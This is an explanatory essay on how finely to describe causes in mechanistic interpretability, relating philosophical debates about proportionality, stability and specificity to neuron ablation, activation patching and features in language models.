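# Choosing the right grain of explanation for neural network behavior

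## What grain means in explanations of neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside trained neural networks produce their outputs. Those parts are formed by training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network does its task well, rather than designed by hand, so researchers have to work out how the trained network operates. They can describe the same network by its single neurons, by groups of connected components, by patterns of activity that stand for concepts, or by the steps of an algorithm. The grain of an explanation is how finely it divides the states of the cause it cites. Philosophers of science debated grain in biology and psychology long before language models existed.

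A riddle about The Lion King asks, in its plainest wording, who killed the father of the film's main character. Answering it takes two steps. The first is to identify the main character as Simba, and the second is to identify his father's killer as Scar. The language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle of this kind with "Scar". Why does it give that answer?

One answer is a group of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata picked out a group of 18. Yavuz (2026) recounts in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that removing the group made the model answer "Simba" and cut the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. A circuit explanation would also cover the connections: which components pick up the film's name, which carry the result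 to the end of the question, and which turn it into the killer's name.

At the grain of features, the explanation is that a pattern of activity standing for Simba forms partway through the network and later layers respond to it. There is good evidence that models do this kind of thing. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to a summary of their work, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model reached "Texas" as an intermediate step before producing "Austin", and when the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, it produced "Sacramento". The last candidate is an algorithm that looks up the main character, then looks up who killed that character's father. A person could carry out the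 same steps on paper, without the network.

All four explanations could be true of the same model, but they still compete because they give different accounts of what the answer depends on. If a few of the 18 neurons would be enough on their own, as Yavuz often found with similar groups in smaller models, then the list of 18 includes detail that makes no difference to the answer.

The right explanation also depends heavily on what exactly needs explaining, which philosophers call the explanandum. Explaining why the model outputs "Scar" rather than "Simba" means finding what gets it from the first step to the second. If the contrast is with "Claudius" instead, we need to explain why the model is dealing with *The Lion King* and not *Hamlet*. The neurons that explain one contrast may not explain the other.

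### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer in turn reads from this list and adds to it. At the end, the model turns the list at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

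Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions, so a head working at the end of the riddle can bring in something that earlier layers computed at the words "Lion King". The MLP works on each position separately, and the neurons are inside it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron as a single unit in the MLP's intermediate layer whose output is one number, its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe what happens to that number next: it multiplies a fixed vector belonging to the neuron, and the product goes into the residual stream. Writing a for activations and w for the fixed vectors, the MLP's whole contribution is

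new stream = old stream + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The vectors stay the same for every input. Only the activations change.

Here, a feature is a pattern across many activations that corresponds to something in the input, such as Texas. The pattern is usually a direction in the space of all possible activation values. Researchers commonly find features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. They turned to this method because single neurons often seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated things. Cammarata recalls that the most famous case was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

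### Removing and replacing activations

To find out which parts of a model matter, researchers run it, overwrite the activations of some components, let the rest of the computation continue, and see how the output changes. Yavuz distinguishes four replacement values. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over other prompts. Resampling uses its value on some other prompt. Activation patching uses its value on a prompt the researcher chose for a reason, such as a question whose correct answer is "Simba".

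Measuring the change requires a contrast, and here the explanandum enters the arithmetic. For the riddle, the margin is

m = logit(Scar) − logit(Simba).

Yavuz measures the effect of an intervention as the drop in m divided by the margin of the undisturbed model. A result of 1 means a tie, and anything above 1 means the model now prefers "Simba".

The values used to replace a component's activations can determine whether the component appears to matter. In one of Yavuz's experiments, the small model Qwen3-0.6B chose between two options for the capital of a country. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the margin between them by 27%, while zeroing 12 random ones did almost nothing. But when Yavuz gave the same 12 selected neurons their average values, or their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly moved. The neurons' activations were nearly constant, typically about 2.5 in size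 and within about 0.12 of their averages. Later layers relied on that constant, which zeroing removed. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information specific to Paris.

Researchers use these tests to argue that a component is necessary or sufficient for a behavior. It is necessary if ablating it destroys the behavior, and sufficient if the behavior survives ablating the others. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) applies both tests to small groups of neurons, such as nine neurons behind the plural "-s" in English. The sufficiency runs also keep a set of "always on" neurons, so they test whether the group is sufficient when those neurons are present.

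"Sufficient" also has a weaker use. Patching a few neurons may be enough to change the model's answer, but that is a much weaker claim than saying those neurons are enough to produce it. Yavuz makes the same point about removals. If removing 18 neurons flips the answer, a sufficient intervention exists, but the necessary mechanism may still be something else.

### Multiple realizability and redundancy

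Multiple realizability means that several different lower-level states can produce the same higher-level state or function. Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* uses the standard example of a gas, in which a great many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature. Similarly, language models with quite different weights can all answer the riddle. Inside one model, different wordings of the question may produce many slightly different patterns of activation that all count as "the character is Simba".

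According to Woodward, temperature counts as a cause of pressure only if setting it to a given value has the same effect for all, or nearly all, of the molecular arrangements that realize that value. A higher-level cause that meets this condition is realization-insensitive. The same condition applies to "The character is Simba". If some of the patterns that count as Simba lead to "Scar" and others to "Mufasa", the label is too coarse to explain the answer.

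Redundancy means that several parts of a single network can do the same job. Suppose that a model answers "Scar" whenever part A or part B is active, and both are active. Ablating either part alone doesn't change the answer, so a researcher who tested parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Ablating both removes the answer. Some redundant parts are inactive until others fail. Yavuz cites earlier work on backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when researchers ablate the ones that usually do the job.

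Redundancy differs from work spread across many neurons. If a hundred neurons each supply a hundredth of the model's margin in favor of the correct answer, none of them is a spare, and removing any one reduces the margin slightly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. That finding alone is consistent with redundancy, spread-out work or a mixture of the two.

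A gas has only one arrangement of molecules at a time, so its realizers are alternatives to one another, whereas redundant parts are all present together. Redundancy does produce multiple realizations. In the example with A and B, the states "A only", "B only" and "both" all realize whatever makes the model answer "Scar". But multiple realization doesn't require redundancy, because two networks can solve the riddle in entirely different ways without either having redundant parts.

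### Two questions inside the word "level"

Researchers tend to discuss grain in terms of levels, with neurons at a low level and algorithms at a high one. Woodward warns that the word "level" mixes several ideas. It can refer to parts and wholes, to what a scientist can safely ignore, or to which calculations are feasible. Two things can be at the same level in one sense but not in another. For example, nuclei and electrons are both parts of molecules, but a chemist who knows a nucleus's mass and charge can ignore nearly everything else inside it, and can't do the same with the electrons.

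*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) draws the most useful distinction for choosing among explanations, between describing the same cause more or less finely and citing different causes. Suppose a car crashes on a bend. We could explain the crash by saying that the car was going at 50 miles an hour rather than 20, or that it was going faster than 30 rather than not. Both explanations describe the same speed, the first more finely than the second. We can tell that they differ in grain because the two descriptions cannot vary independently, since a car going at 50 must be exceeding 30. A wet road and an angry driver can vary independently, so they are separate causes, and choosing between them is not a choice of grain.

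Suppose a driver presses the pedal and the car speeds up. One explanation links the pedal to the acceleration and treats the engine as a black box. Another traces how each part of the engine moves the next. Franklin-Hall calls this the macro-micro axis and distinguishes it from the coarse-fine axis. If we judge an explanation by how many what-if questions it lets us answer, more detail is always better on the macro-micro axis. Someone who understands the engine can answer every question that someone with the black-box explanation can, and can also work out what would happen if the link between pedal and acceleration broke. On the coarse-fine axis, extra detail may add nothing. If a car would have crashed at either 50 or 51, knowing that it was going 50 doesn't help explain the crash.

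Several disputes in interpretability are about how coarse or fine a description should be. One concerns feature splitting. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a sparse autoencoder yields fewer broad features or more narrow ones depending on the experimenter's choices, and that there is no agreed principle for picking the right number. Another concerns weak activations. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one large model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In effect, they replaced a fine description of each neuron's state with a coarser one in which all weak values count as off. How much detail one can drop this way varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in each of 23 models and found that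 larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

The disagreement over whether to study a model's behavior or its internals lies on the macro-micro axis. Many algorithms can compute the same function, so even a perfect description of the model's output for every input doesn't show which algorithm it uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) account for this in their standards for explanations in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

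It is harder to say whether neurons or features are the finer grain. A feature that is a direction in a layer's activations describes that layer coarsely, because many patterns of neuron activity give the feature the same value. But a dictionary can contain more features than the layer has neurons, so the full set of features isn't simply coarser. Part of the debate is about which units are cleaner, not about grain. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. This weakens one reason for abandoning neurons but doesn't settle how finely to describe them.

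The two-step algorithm for the riddle falls under both headings. It opens a black box by describing how the question leads to "Scar", but it is coarser than a description of the neurons because "the character is Simba" groups many activation patterns together. Someone who asks whether the algorithm is "too high-level" could be making either complaint, and each would need different evidence to answer.

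### Marr's levels and the three criteria

Many researchers use three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the levels with a cash register. Its computation is addition, its algorithm could use decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and its parts could be gears or silicon.

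Marr's levels sort questions but don't set how fine-grained the answers should be. An algorithm for the riddle, for example, might have two steps or twenty. Researchers also disagree about which level neurons belong to. He et al. count as a finding about implementation a set of neurons that encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "implementation" for the matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them, and they point out that there is almost nothing left to learn about these.

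Williams and colleagues doubt that any one decomposition is correct independent of the researcher's purpose. But some philosophers of causation think the causal facts themselves can make one true explanation better than another, and they have proposed three criteria. Proportionality means that the description of the cause includes all the detail that makes a difference to the effect and no more. Stability means that the causal relation still holds when background conditions change, for instance when someone rewords the riddle. Specificity means that different states of the cause produce different states of the effect, as when replacing "Texas" with "California" produces "Sacramento" and not just a wrong answer.

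## Proportionality and the problem of choosing variables

The best-known argument that a coarse explanation can be better than a fine one comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In his example, a square peg is slightly too wide at the corners to go through a round hole in a rigid board. We could explain this by saying that the peg is square and the hole is round, or by listing the position of every particle in the peg and the board and working out that no path takes the peg through the hole. Both explanations are true, but Putnam thought the one about shapes was better, because countless other arrangements of particles would make up the same shapes and give the same result.

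Elliott Sober replied in 1999 that the answer about shapes covers more cases, but the answer about particles may be deeper. It can explain why the peg and the board stay rigid when someone pushes them together, which the answer about shapes assumes. Scientists want both breadth and depth, and Sober saw no objective rule for ranking one above the other.

The peg example mixes two questions, because the particle explanation both opens a black box and adds detail. Stephen Yablo's 1992 pigeon example isolates the question of detail. Someone trains a pigeon to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no other color. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. Most people prefer to say that it pecked because the target was red, rather than because it was scarlet.

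In Yablo's explanation of this preference, a coarse property screens off a finer one if the effect would still have happened with the coarse property present and the finer one absent. A cause is proportional to its effect if it is "enough for" the effect and the effect "requires" it. It is enough if it screens off every finer version of itself, and it is required if no coarser version screens it off. Red meets both conditions. It screens off scarlet, because a crimson target would also have made the pigeon peck, and "brightly colored" doesn't screen off red, because the pigeon would have ignored a bright green target.

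### Woodward's condition

Woodward's theory of causation starts from a much weaker test. X is a cause of Y if, in some circumstances, some intervention that changes X also changes Y. Anything with at least two possible values can serve as X or Y. Both "scarlet" and "red" pass this test, because repainting the scarlet target blue would stop the pecking. Ranking the causes that pass requires a further criterion.

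In 2010 Woodward proposed a condition for this, which Franklin-Hall quotes whole. There should be a systematic pattern in how the states of the effect depend on the states of the cause when someone intervenes, and the pattern should at least come close to an ideal with two parts:

- (a) The description of the cause conveys, openly or by implication, accurate information about when each alternative state of the effect would occur.
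- (b) It conveys nothing else, so the cause has no alternative states that make no difference to the effect.

A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" violates (a), because it implies that a crimson target would stop the pecking. A variable with a separate value for every shade violates (b), because changing the target from scarlet to crimson doesn't affect the pecking. "Red" and "not red" satisfy both parts. The condition seems to determine the right grain from the causal facts and a choice of effect, which Sober thought impossible.

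### Scarlet against cyan

Franklin-Hall points out that "the target was scarlet" leaves the contrast unstated. Defenders of proportionality usually fill it in with "not scarlet", and the fine explanation then does worse than the coarse one. If we fill it in with "cyan" instead, the variable has just two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so each value of the cause corresponds to one value of the effect. This variable satisfies (a) and (b) exactly as well as "red" and "not red", so the condition gives no reason to prefer either.

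The same trick works for variables other than color. Suppose a pigeon pecks whenever it has at least 20 grams on its back, and someone puts 30 grams there. "30 grams rather than 10" satisfies proportionality as well as "at least 20 grams rather than less". In general, we can describe the actual state of the cause in any amount of detail and pair it with one equally detailed state that would have prevented the effect. Such a state exists if the effect depended on the cause at all.

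A single activation-patching experiment can follow this recipe. Suppose a researcher replaces all the activations leaving a middle layer on the *Lion King* riddle with those from a similar question, and the answer changes from "Scar" to "Simba". We can define a variable whose only two values are those two patterns of activations, each many thousands of numbers long. Each value goes with a different answer, so the variable satisfies Woodward's condition. Taken literally, the condition therefore makes "this exact pattern rather than that one" as good an explanation as "the character is Simba", even though the experiment doesn't show which numbers mattered or whether a slightly different pattern would also have produced "Scar".

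### A variable that covers everything

The scarlet-and-cyan variable leaves out almost every color. We could fix this by requiring the values of the cause to cover all the ways the effect, or its absence, might come about. Franklin-Hall calls this requirement exhaustivity and suspects that defenders of proportionality had it in mind all along. "Red rather than not red" is then a better explanation than "scarlet rather than cyan", because it also covers crimson, purple and green.

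But suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. Then the variable that covers the most has the values "red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" and "none of these". These values also correspond one-to-one with pecking and not pecking, so the repaired condition ranks this variable above "red".

Almost any event could have come about in several ways, so this problem is widespread. An ecologist might explain a shortage of rabbits by a boom in the number of foxes the season before. Under the repaired condition, the better explanation would be "a fox boom, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens". Scientists don't explain things this way. Franklin-Hall calls the problem "explanatory hypoxia", meaning that the explanation is so abstract that it contains almost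 nothing about what actually happened.

Keeping "red" but changing its contrast from "a target of another color" to "no red target" would cover every possibility but get some of them wrong, because a pigeon with no red target in front of it still pecks if someone tickles it. Another proposal is to use several variables, one each for color, food, tickling and stimulation, and require only that they cover the possibilities between them. Franklin-Hall replies that "scarlet rather than cyan" could then return as one of the variables. Franklin-Hall argues that also requiring stability doesn't help, because one can write the necessary background conditions into the disjunction.

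In a language model, the counterpart is a variable meaning "whatever makes the model output this token". Many inputs could make a model produce "Scar", including the riddle, a request to name the villain of *The Lion King*, and an instruction to repeat the word. Let W be 1 when the activations leaving a certain layer are in any state that leads to "Scar", and 0 otherwise. W predicts whether the model outputs "Scar" under every intervention on that layer and draws no unnecessary distinctions, but it doesn't explain how the model solved the riddle. A researcher could end up with something close to W without intending to, by using a very flexible alignment map to translate activations into the variables of an algorithm.

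### A condition on causation or a virtue of explanation

Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued against proportionality in 2012 with an arithmetic example, which Woodward (2018) discusses in *Explanatory Autonomy*. Suppose Y depends on X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. X is in fact 3, so Y is 6. If a cause may include no more than the effect needs, then "X is 3" is too specific, since X being 22 would also have made Y 6. That would suggest that X's being 3 did not cause Y to be 6, which seems absurd. The example also counts against part (b) of Woodward's condition, which penalizes any cause with two states that have the same effect.

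Neural networks contain many functions like this. GELU, which many transformers apply inside their MLPs, turns inputs of −0.5 and about −1.05 into the same output, about −0.154. When the input is −0.5, nobody would deny that it caused the output just because −1.05 would have had the same result.

How serious the objection is depends on what proportionality is for. A claim that fails proportionality is false if proportionality is a condition on causation, but if it is a virtue of explanations, the claim can be true but worse than a rival. Philosophers disagree about which of these Yablo meant. In *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024) read Yablo as holding that "the scarlet color caused the pecking" is false. Woodward thinks Yablo intended nothing so strong. On a third view, a disproportionate claim is true and explanatory but odd to assert in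 conversation.

The stricter reading is attractive in the philosophy of mind. Suppose a monkey's intention to reach for something causes it to reach, and so does the neural state that realizes the intention. The reach then seems to have more causes than it needs. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, describes how several philosophers avoid this problem by holding that the neural state is too specific to cause the reach, which leaves the intention as the only cause. In interpretability, the same reasoning would imply that a particular pattern of activations did not cause the answer "Scar" whenever a coarser description was the proportional one. That is hard to accept when a researcher can change the answer by overwriting those activations.

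Eberhardt and colleagues offer a better argument against the strict reading by asking what effects the scarlet color had, rather than what caused the pecking. If only proportional causes are causes, the answer may have to be "none". But anyone who can present the pigeon with scarlet food can make it peck, so pecking is an effect of the scarlet color. Woodward adds that proportionality, unlike truth, comes in degrees.

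Redundancy gives another reason to treat proportionality as a virtue rather than a condition on causation. In a standard example from the survey, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, but Billy would have thrown one if she hadn't. Suzy's throw caused the break, even though whether the window breaks doesn't depend on whether she throws. Backup heads in a language model are in Billy's position. The survey also borrows a case from J. L. Mackie in which a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut, although half the sledgehammer would have been enough. It is unclear whether the cause is the whole hammer or half of it, and if half, which half. The same question arises for a group of 18 neurons if a few of them would suffice. If proportionality is a condition on causation, one of these descriptions has to be false. If it is a virtue, the descriptions only have to be ranked, though in the chestnut case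 even the ranking isn't obvious.

### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward accepts that the scarlet-and-cyan variable is a counterexample to the 2010 condition, and replaces that condition. Under the new version, other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation that more fully represents how the effect depends on its causes, without including any dependence that doesn't exist. "Scarlet rather than cyan" is a worse explanation because it leaves out what the pigeon does with crimson and green. Shapiro and Sober's function is no longer a problem, because the new version doesn't require each state of the cause to have its own effect.

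The drawback is that a variable with a separate value for every shade represents the pigeon's behavior just as fully as "red" does, if it is combined with a rule that links the red shades to pecking and all the others to not pecking. Woodward accepts that proportionality is therefore compatible with the coarse variable but doesn't require it.

What makes the coarse variable permissible is a relation that Woodward calls conditional irrelevance. Let X be a coarse variable, Z a finer description of the same system, and E the effect. Z is irrelevant to E conditional on X if

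- some interventions on X change E;
- some interventions on Z change E;
- after an intervention has fixed X, no further change to Z that is compatible with that value of X changes E.

Writing "do" for a value that someone sets by intervention, the last requirement is

P(E | do(X = x), do(Z = z)) = P(E | do(X = x), do(Z = z′))

for every z and z′ compatible with x. Once we have fixed that the target is red, its exact shade makes no difference. Conditional irrelevance is stronger than multiple realizability and close to realization-insensitivity.

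Woodward doesn't expect the relation to hold perfectly very often. Even for temperature and pressure, it has a vanishingly small set of exceptions. Still, an engineer can model a bulldozer without modeling its quarks. But facts about neurons probably affect a person's behavior even when the psychological facts are fixed, and in that case Woodward thinks an explanation that combines the two is better than a purely psychological one.

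Woodward also has a practical reason for using coarse explanations: fine ones often don't exist. No one has derived the behavior of the stock market from particle physics, and Woodward compares only explanations that someone can produce. This argument is weaker for neural networks, because a researcher with the weights can calculate the result of any intervention on any activation. The finest description is therefore within reach, but researchers still lack a compact statement of the pattern in those results.

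Interpretability researchers could test for conditional irrelevance by holding "the character is Simba" fixed, varying the rest of the layer's activations, and checking whether the model still answers "Scar".

But conditional irrelevance can't rule out the near-empty disjunction. Once we know that the pigeon was shown the red target, given the food, tickled or stimulated, it makes no difference to the pecking which of these happened, as long as at least one did. W satisfies the condition trivially, because if the layer is in a state that leads to "Scar", then by definition no further fact about its activations can change the answer.

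### One variable or several

Woodward rejects the disjunction of color and tickling with a separate argument about when two things belong in one variable. The values of a single variable exclude each other. For example, a target can't be both scarlet all over and crimson all over. The color of the target and the tickling of the pigeon can occur in any combination, so they are separate variables, each with its own causal path to the pecking. Blindfolding the pigeon blocks only the path from color, which a single variable combining the two can't represent. The requirement that separate variables can vary independently also seems to answer Franklin-Hall's worry that "scarlet rather than cyan" could return as one variable among several. A second variable for the remaining colors would describe the same target, so its value would depend on the first.

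Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, reaches a similar verdict by asking what explanations of single events are for. On Blanchard's view, they should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. Covering more possibilities improves an explanation if the new ones are alternatives to those it already covers. We learn everything from "red" that we learn from "scarlet rather than cyan", because turning the target cyan is one way of making it not red. We also learn from "red" that changing the target's color alone would have prevented the peck. We don't learn this from the disjunction of red, food and tickling, because making the disjunction false means controlling the food and the tickling too. The disjunction also suggests that withholding food might have prevented the peck, although no food was being offered.

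In Blanchard's second example, Suzy breaks a window by throwing a rock at 3.8 meters per second, though any speed above 3 would have broken it. "She threw it faster than 3 meters per second" is a better explanation than the exact speed, and also better than "she threw it faster than 3 meters per second, or a bomb went off nearby".

This test may rule out too much, as *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* also notes. A "red stimulus" might be a red tile or a red shirt, and the colors of the tile and the shirt can vary independently, so "red stimulus" may be a disguised disjunction. Blanchard answers that the phrase refers to the particular object in front of the pigeon. This answer works when there is one obvious object.

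In a neural network, it is less clear what would justify choosing one variable over another. Suppose one attention head passes on the result of the two-step reasoning, and another copies words from the prompt. Researchers can patch either head alone, so Woodward and Blanchard can both reject a variable meaning "at least one of these heads is promoting 'Scar'", because it combines two variables and hides which one mattered for the riddle.

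Researchers can't reject W so easily. A layer can be in only one complete state at a time, just as a target can be only one color all over. Because the states that W groups together exclude one another, W counts as a single variable by Woodward's test. Under Blanchard's rule, it is then preferable to any variable that covers fewer of those states. To rule W out, researchers would have to divide the layer into parts that vary independently, such as heads, neurons or features, before applying the test, but they were hoping to find out which parts to use.

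### Determinate intervention effects

Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, go back to Yablo and rebuild proportionality with a tool from machine learning. Causal feature learning is a method for constructing coarse variables out of fine data, such as the pixels of an image. It begins with a space of fine-grained states and an effect Y, and puts two states in the same group when setting either of them has the same effect:

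x₁ ~ x₂ if and only if P(Y = y | do(x₁)) = P(Y = y | do(x₂)) for every value y.

For the pigeon, let the states be hues from 0 to 360 degrees. Setting any red hue makes the probability of a peck 1, and setting any other hue makes it 0, so the method splits the hues into red and not red. A variable has determinate intervention effects if all the fine states within each of its values affect Y in the same way. The variable with values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" doesn't, because "not scarlet" includes both crimson and cyan. The proportional variable is the coarsest one with determinate intervention effects.

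Fang and Zhang extend the method to compare variables that cover different parts of the space. Scarlet is a kind of red and cyan is a kind of not-red, so "scarlet or cyan" counts as a finer version of "red or not red". Both variables have determinate effects, and the method selects the coarser one.

Fang and Zhang also give a reason for preferring the coarser variable. Suppose that "red or not red" has determinate effects and makes a difference to pecking. Then any shade of red has the same effect as red in general, and any other color has the same effect as not-red in general. Those effects differ, so the contrast between any shade of red and any other color makes a difference too. The claim about red therefore implies the claim about scarlet and cyan, the claim about crimson and amber, and so on for every such pair, but the claim about scarlet and cyan implies nothing about crimson. Shapiro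 and Sober noticed part of this in 2007, when they argued that a difference made at a coarse level always implies one at a finer level. Fang and Zhang find it a little ironic that they later attacked proportionality.

This is a stronger answer to the scarlet-and-cyan problem than Woodward's. Its definitions imply that "red" is preferable to a variable with a value for every shade, whereas Woodward's account only permits using "red".

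The method does much less about the disjunction, because its result depends on the space we start from. If the states are only hues, it finds red. But if each state also includes whether the pigeon is getting food, tickling or stimulation, "not red" no longer has a determinate effect, since whether the pigeon pecks when shown a green target depends on whether someone is tickling it. The coarsest variable that passes is then Franklin-Hall's disjunction.

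For a language model, an obvious space to start from is the set of all possible activations leaving some layer, because everything the later layers compute depends on them. If the effect is whether the model's most probable token is "Scar", the method sorts these states into those that lead to "Scar" and those that don't. The resulting variable is W, so the proportional variable is also the near-empty one.

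Changing the effect to be explained can reverse the result. Suppose the effect is now the exact probability the model gives to every token. A state that gives "Scar" a probability of 0.90 must then be in a different group from one that gives it 0.91, and almost no two states will share a group. For the same network, the definition now yields nearly the finest description of the layer instead of one of the coarsest.

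Could a similar rule choose the explanandum for us? Eberhardt and colleagues consider how finely to describe an effect when we already have the cause. Their proposal is to choose the finest effect on which the cause still has determinate effects, so that we credit the scarlet food with making the pigeon peck and not merely with making it touch the food. But there may be no single finest one. Suppose an effect has four possible states, and setting the cause gives them the probabilities

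0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 or 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3,

depending on details that the cause variable ignores. If we merge the first state with the second and the third with the fourth, each pair has a probability of 0.5 either way, so the effect is determinate. Merging the first with the third and the second with the fourth works equally well. Neither grouping is finer than the other.

Strict determinacy is also hard to satisfy. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that it is physically possible for a red target to be presented along with a stray particle that has enough momentum to kill the pigeon, so even "red" doesn't strictly guarantee pecking. Networks likely have similar exceptions. If a researcher multiplied a pattern that stands for Simba by a thousand, the model might well produce nonsense. Strict determinacy would therefore rule out most useful labels. Woodward's weaker standard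 avoids this by requiring only that almost all cases, or the likely ones, agree, but someone then has to decide which activations count as likely.

### Limits on which variables count

Franklin-Hall concludes that proportionality needs a separate restriction on which variables are candidates. One option is to admit only natural properties, the ones that mark real divisions in the world, as the philosopher David Lewis proposed. Franklin-Hall suspects that philosophers would end up counting as natural whatever properties scientists already use.

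Naturalness may also be the wrong criterion for choosing variables. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses an example in which the pigeon has learned to peck at yellow objects as well as red ones. Physicists then discover that all and only the red or yellow objects reflect a special kind of photon, which the pigeon's eye can't distinguish from any other. "Red or yellow" turns out to be a fairly natural property, but it explains the pecking no better than it did before.

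A related proposal is that variables should be cohesive, meaning that the states grouped under one value should resemble one another. A strict version would require those states to form a convex region, so that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. This suits interpretability because activations already have a geometry. If a feature is a direction, then "the feature is above a certain strength" picks out a convex region. By contrast, the states that W groups together in a middle layer may be scattered across the space, since the model could produce "Scar" through quite different computations when given the riddle and when told to repeat a word.

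However, convexity doesn't exclude W, the emptiest variable of all, at the end of the network. There the model typically computes each token's logit as a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, after a rescaling that doesn't affect which token has the highest logit. "Scar" has the highest logit wherever its sum is larger than every other token's. Each of those comparisons divides the space along a flat boundary, and the region on the "Scar" side of all the boundaries is convex, so W can be perfectly cohesive there.

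The other limit Franklin-Hall considers is practical. John Campbell suggests preferring variables that we can presently control. It is much easier to change what people do by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, so this would favor psychological explanations of their behavior. Franklin-Hall objects that the right level of explanation would then change whenever someone invented a new instrument. In a neural network the proposal rules out few variables, because researchers with access to the model can set any activation to any value. They can switch "the character is Simba" on and off, and do the same with W by copying in a state from any run that ended in another word.

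## Stability and specificity

Proportionality compares descriptions of a cause while the surrounding circumstances stay the same. Stability depends on whether the causal relationship still holds when those circumstances change, and specificity depends on how much control the cause gives over the effect.

### Which circumstances count

Pressing a car's accelerator makes the car speed up, but not if the pedal has come loose from the engine. Woodward's theory allows exceptions like this, as long as the relation holds in the circumstances of the event we are explaining. The wider the range of circumstances in which the relation holds, the more stable it is.

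*Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) takes its definition of a background circumstance from Woodward. A state of affairs is in the background of "X causes Y" if the values of X and Y give no explicit information about whether it holds. "The driver pressed the pedal" leaves open whether the pedal is connected, so a loose pedal is a background circumstance. If we say "the driver pressed a connected pedal", the connection becomes part of the cause. What counts as background therefore depends partly on the explanation's wording.

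One causal claim is clearly more stable than another if it holds everywhere the other does and in further circumstances too. If each holds in places where the other fails, we have to decide how much each circumstance matters. Woodward gives most weight to circumstances we regard as salient and important, which leaves much of the decision to whoever is asking. According to a common defense of this approach, described in *Causal selection in context* (2025), people's interests play a part, but stability is still a general respect in which causal relationships differ. For example, a driver may care about icy roads and not about deep water, but this doesn't affect whether the pedal works on ice.

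Stability also differs from average strength. Suppose ablating one group of neurons halves a model's margin for the right answer on every wording of a riddle, while ablating another group removes the whole margin on half of the wordings and does nothing on the rest. The average effect is the same, but only the first group's effect is stable. Blanchard and colleagues make the same point about causes that work strongly in some parts of a population and not at all in others.

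### Breadth and guidance

Blanchard and colleagues argue that philosophers have used "stability" for two different virtues, which they call breadth and guidance. Suppose a gene makes people take risks, and some carriers go bungee jumping. "The gene causes bungee jumping" fails for carriers who can't afford to jump or have nowhere to do it, but "the gene causes risk-taking" still holds for them, because they can drive recklessly instead. The claim about risk-taking is broader because it holds wherever the claim about bungee jumping does, and also in other circumstances.

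A claim can also become broader while the effect stays the same. Pregnancy sometimes causes a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung, by causing thrombosis, but smoking can cause thrombosis too. "Thrombosis causes embolisms" is therefore broader than "pregnancy causes embolisms". Claims about the later links in a causal chain tend to be broader than claims about the whole chain. In a neural network, preferring broader claims would likewise tend to favor components near the output, which can affect the answer however the earlier layers processed the input.

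Guidance means stating the conditions that a causal relation needs. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" leaves out that only low-density cholesterol does this. Naming the low-density kind shows which cases the claim holds in, though it doesn't make the claim hold in any more of them.

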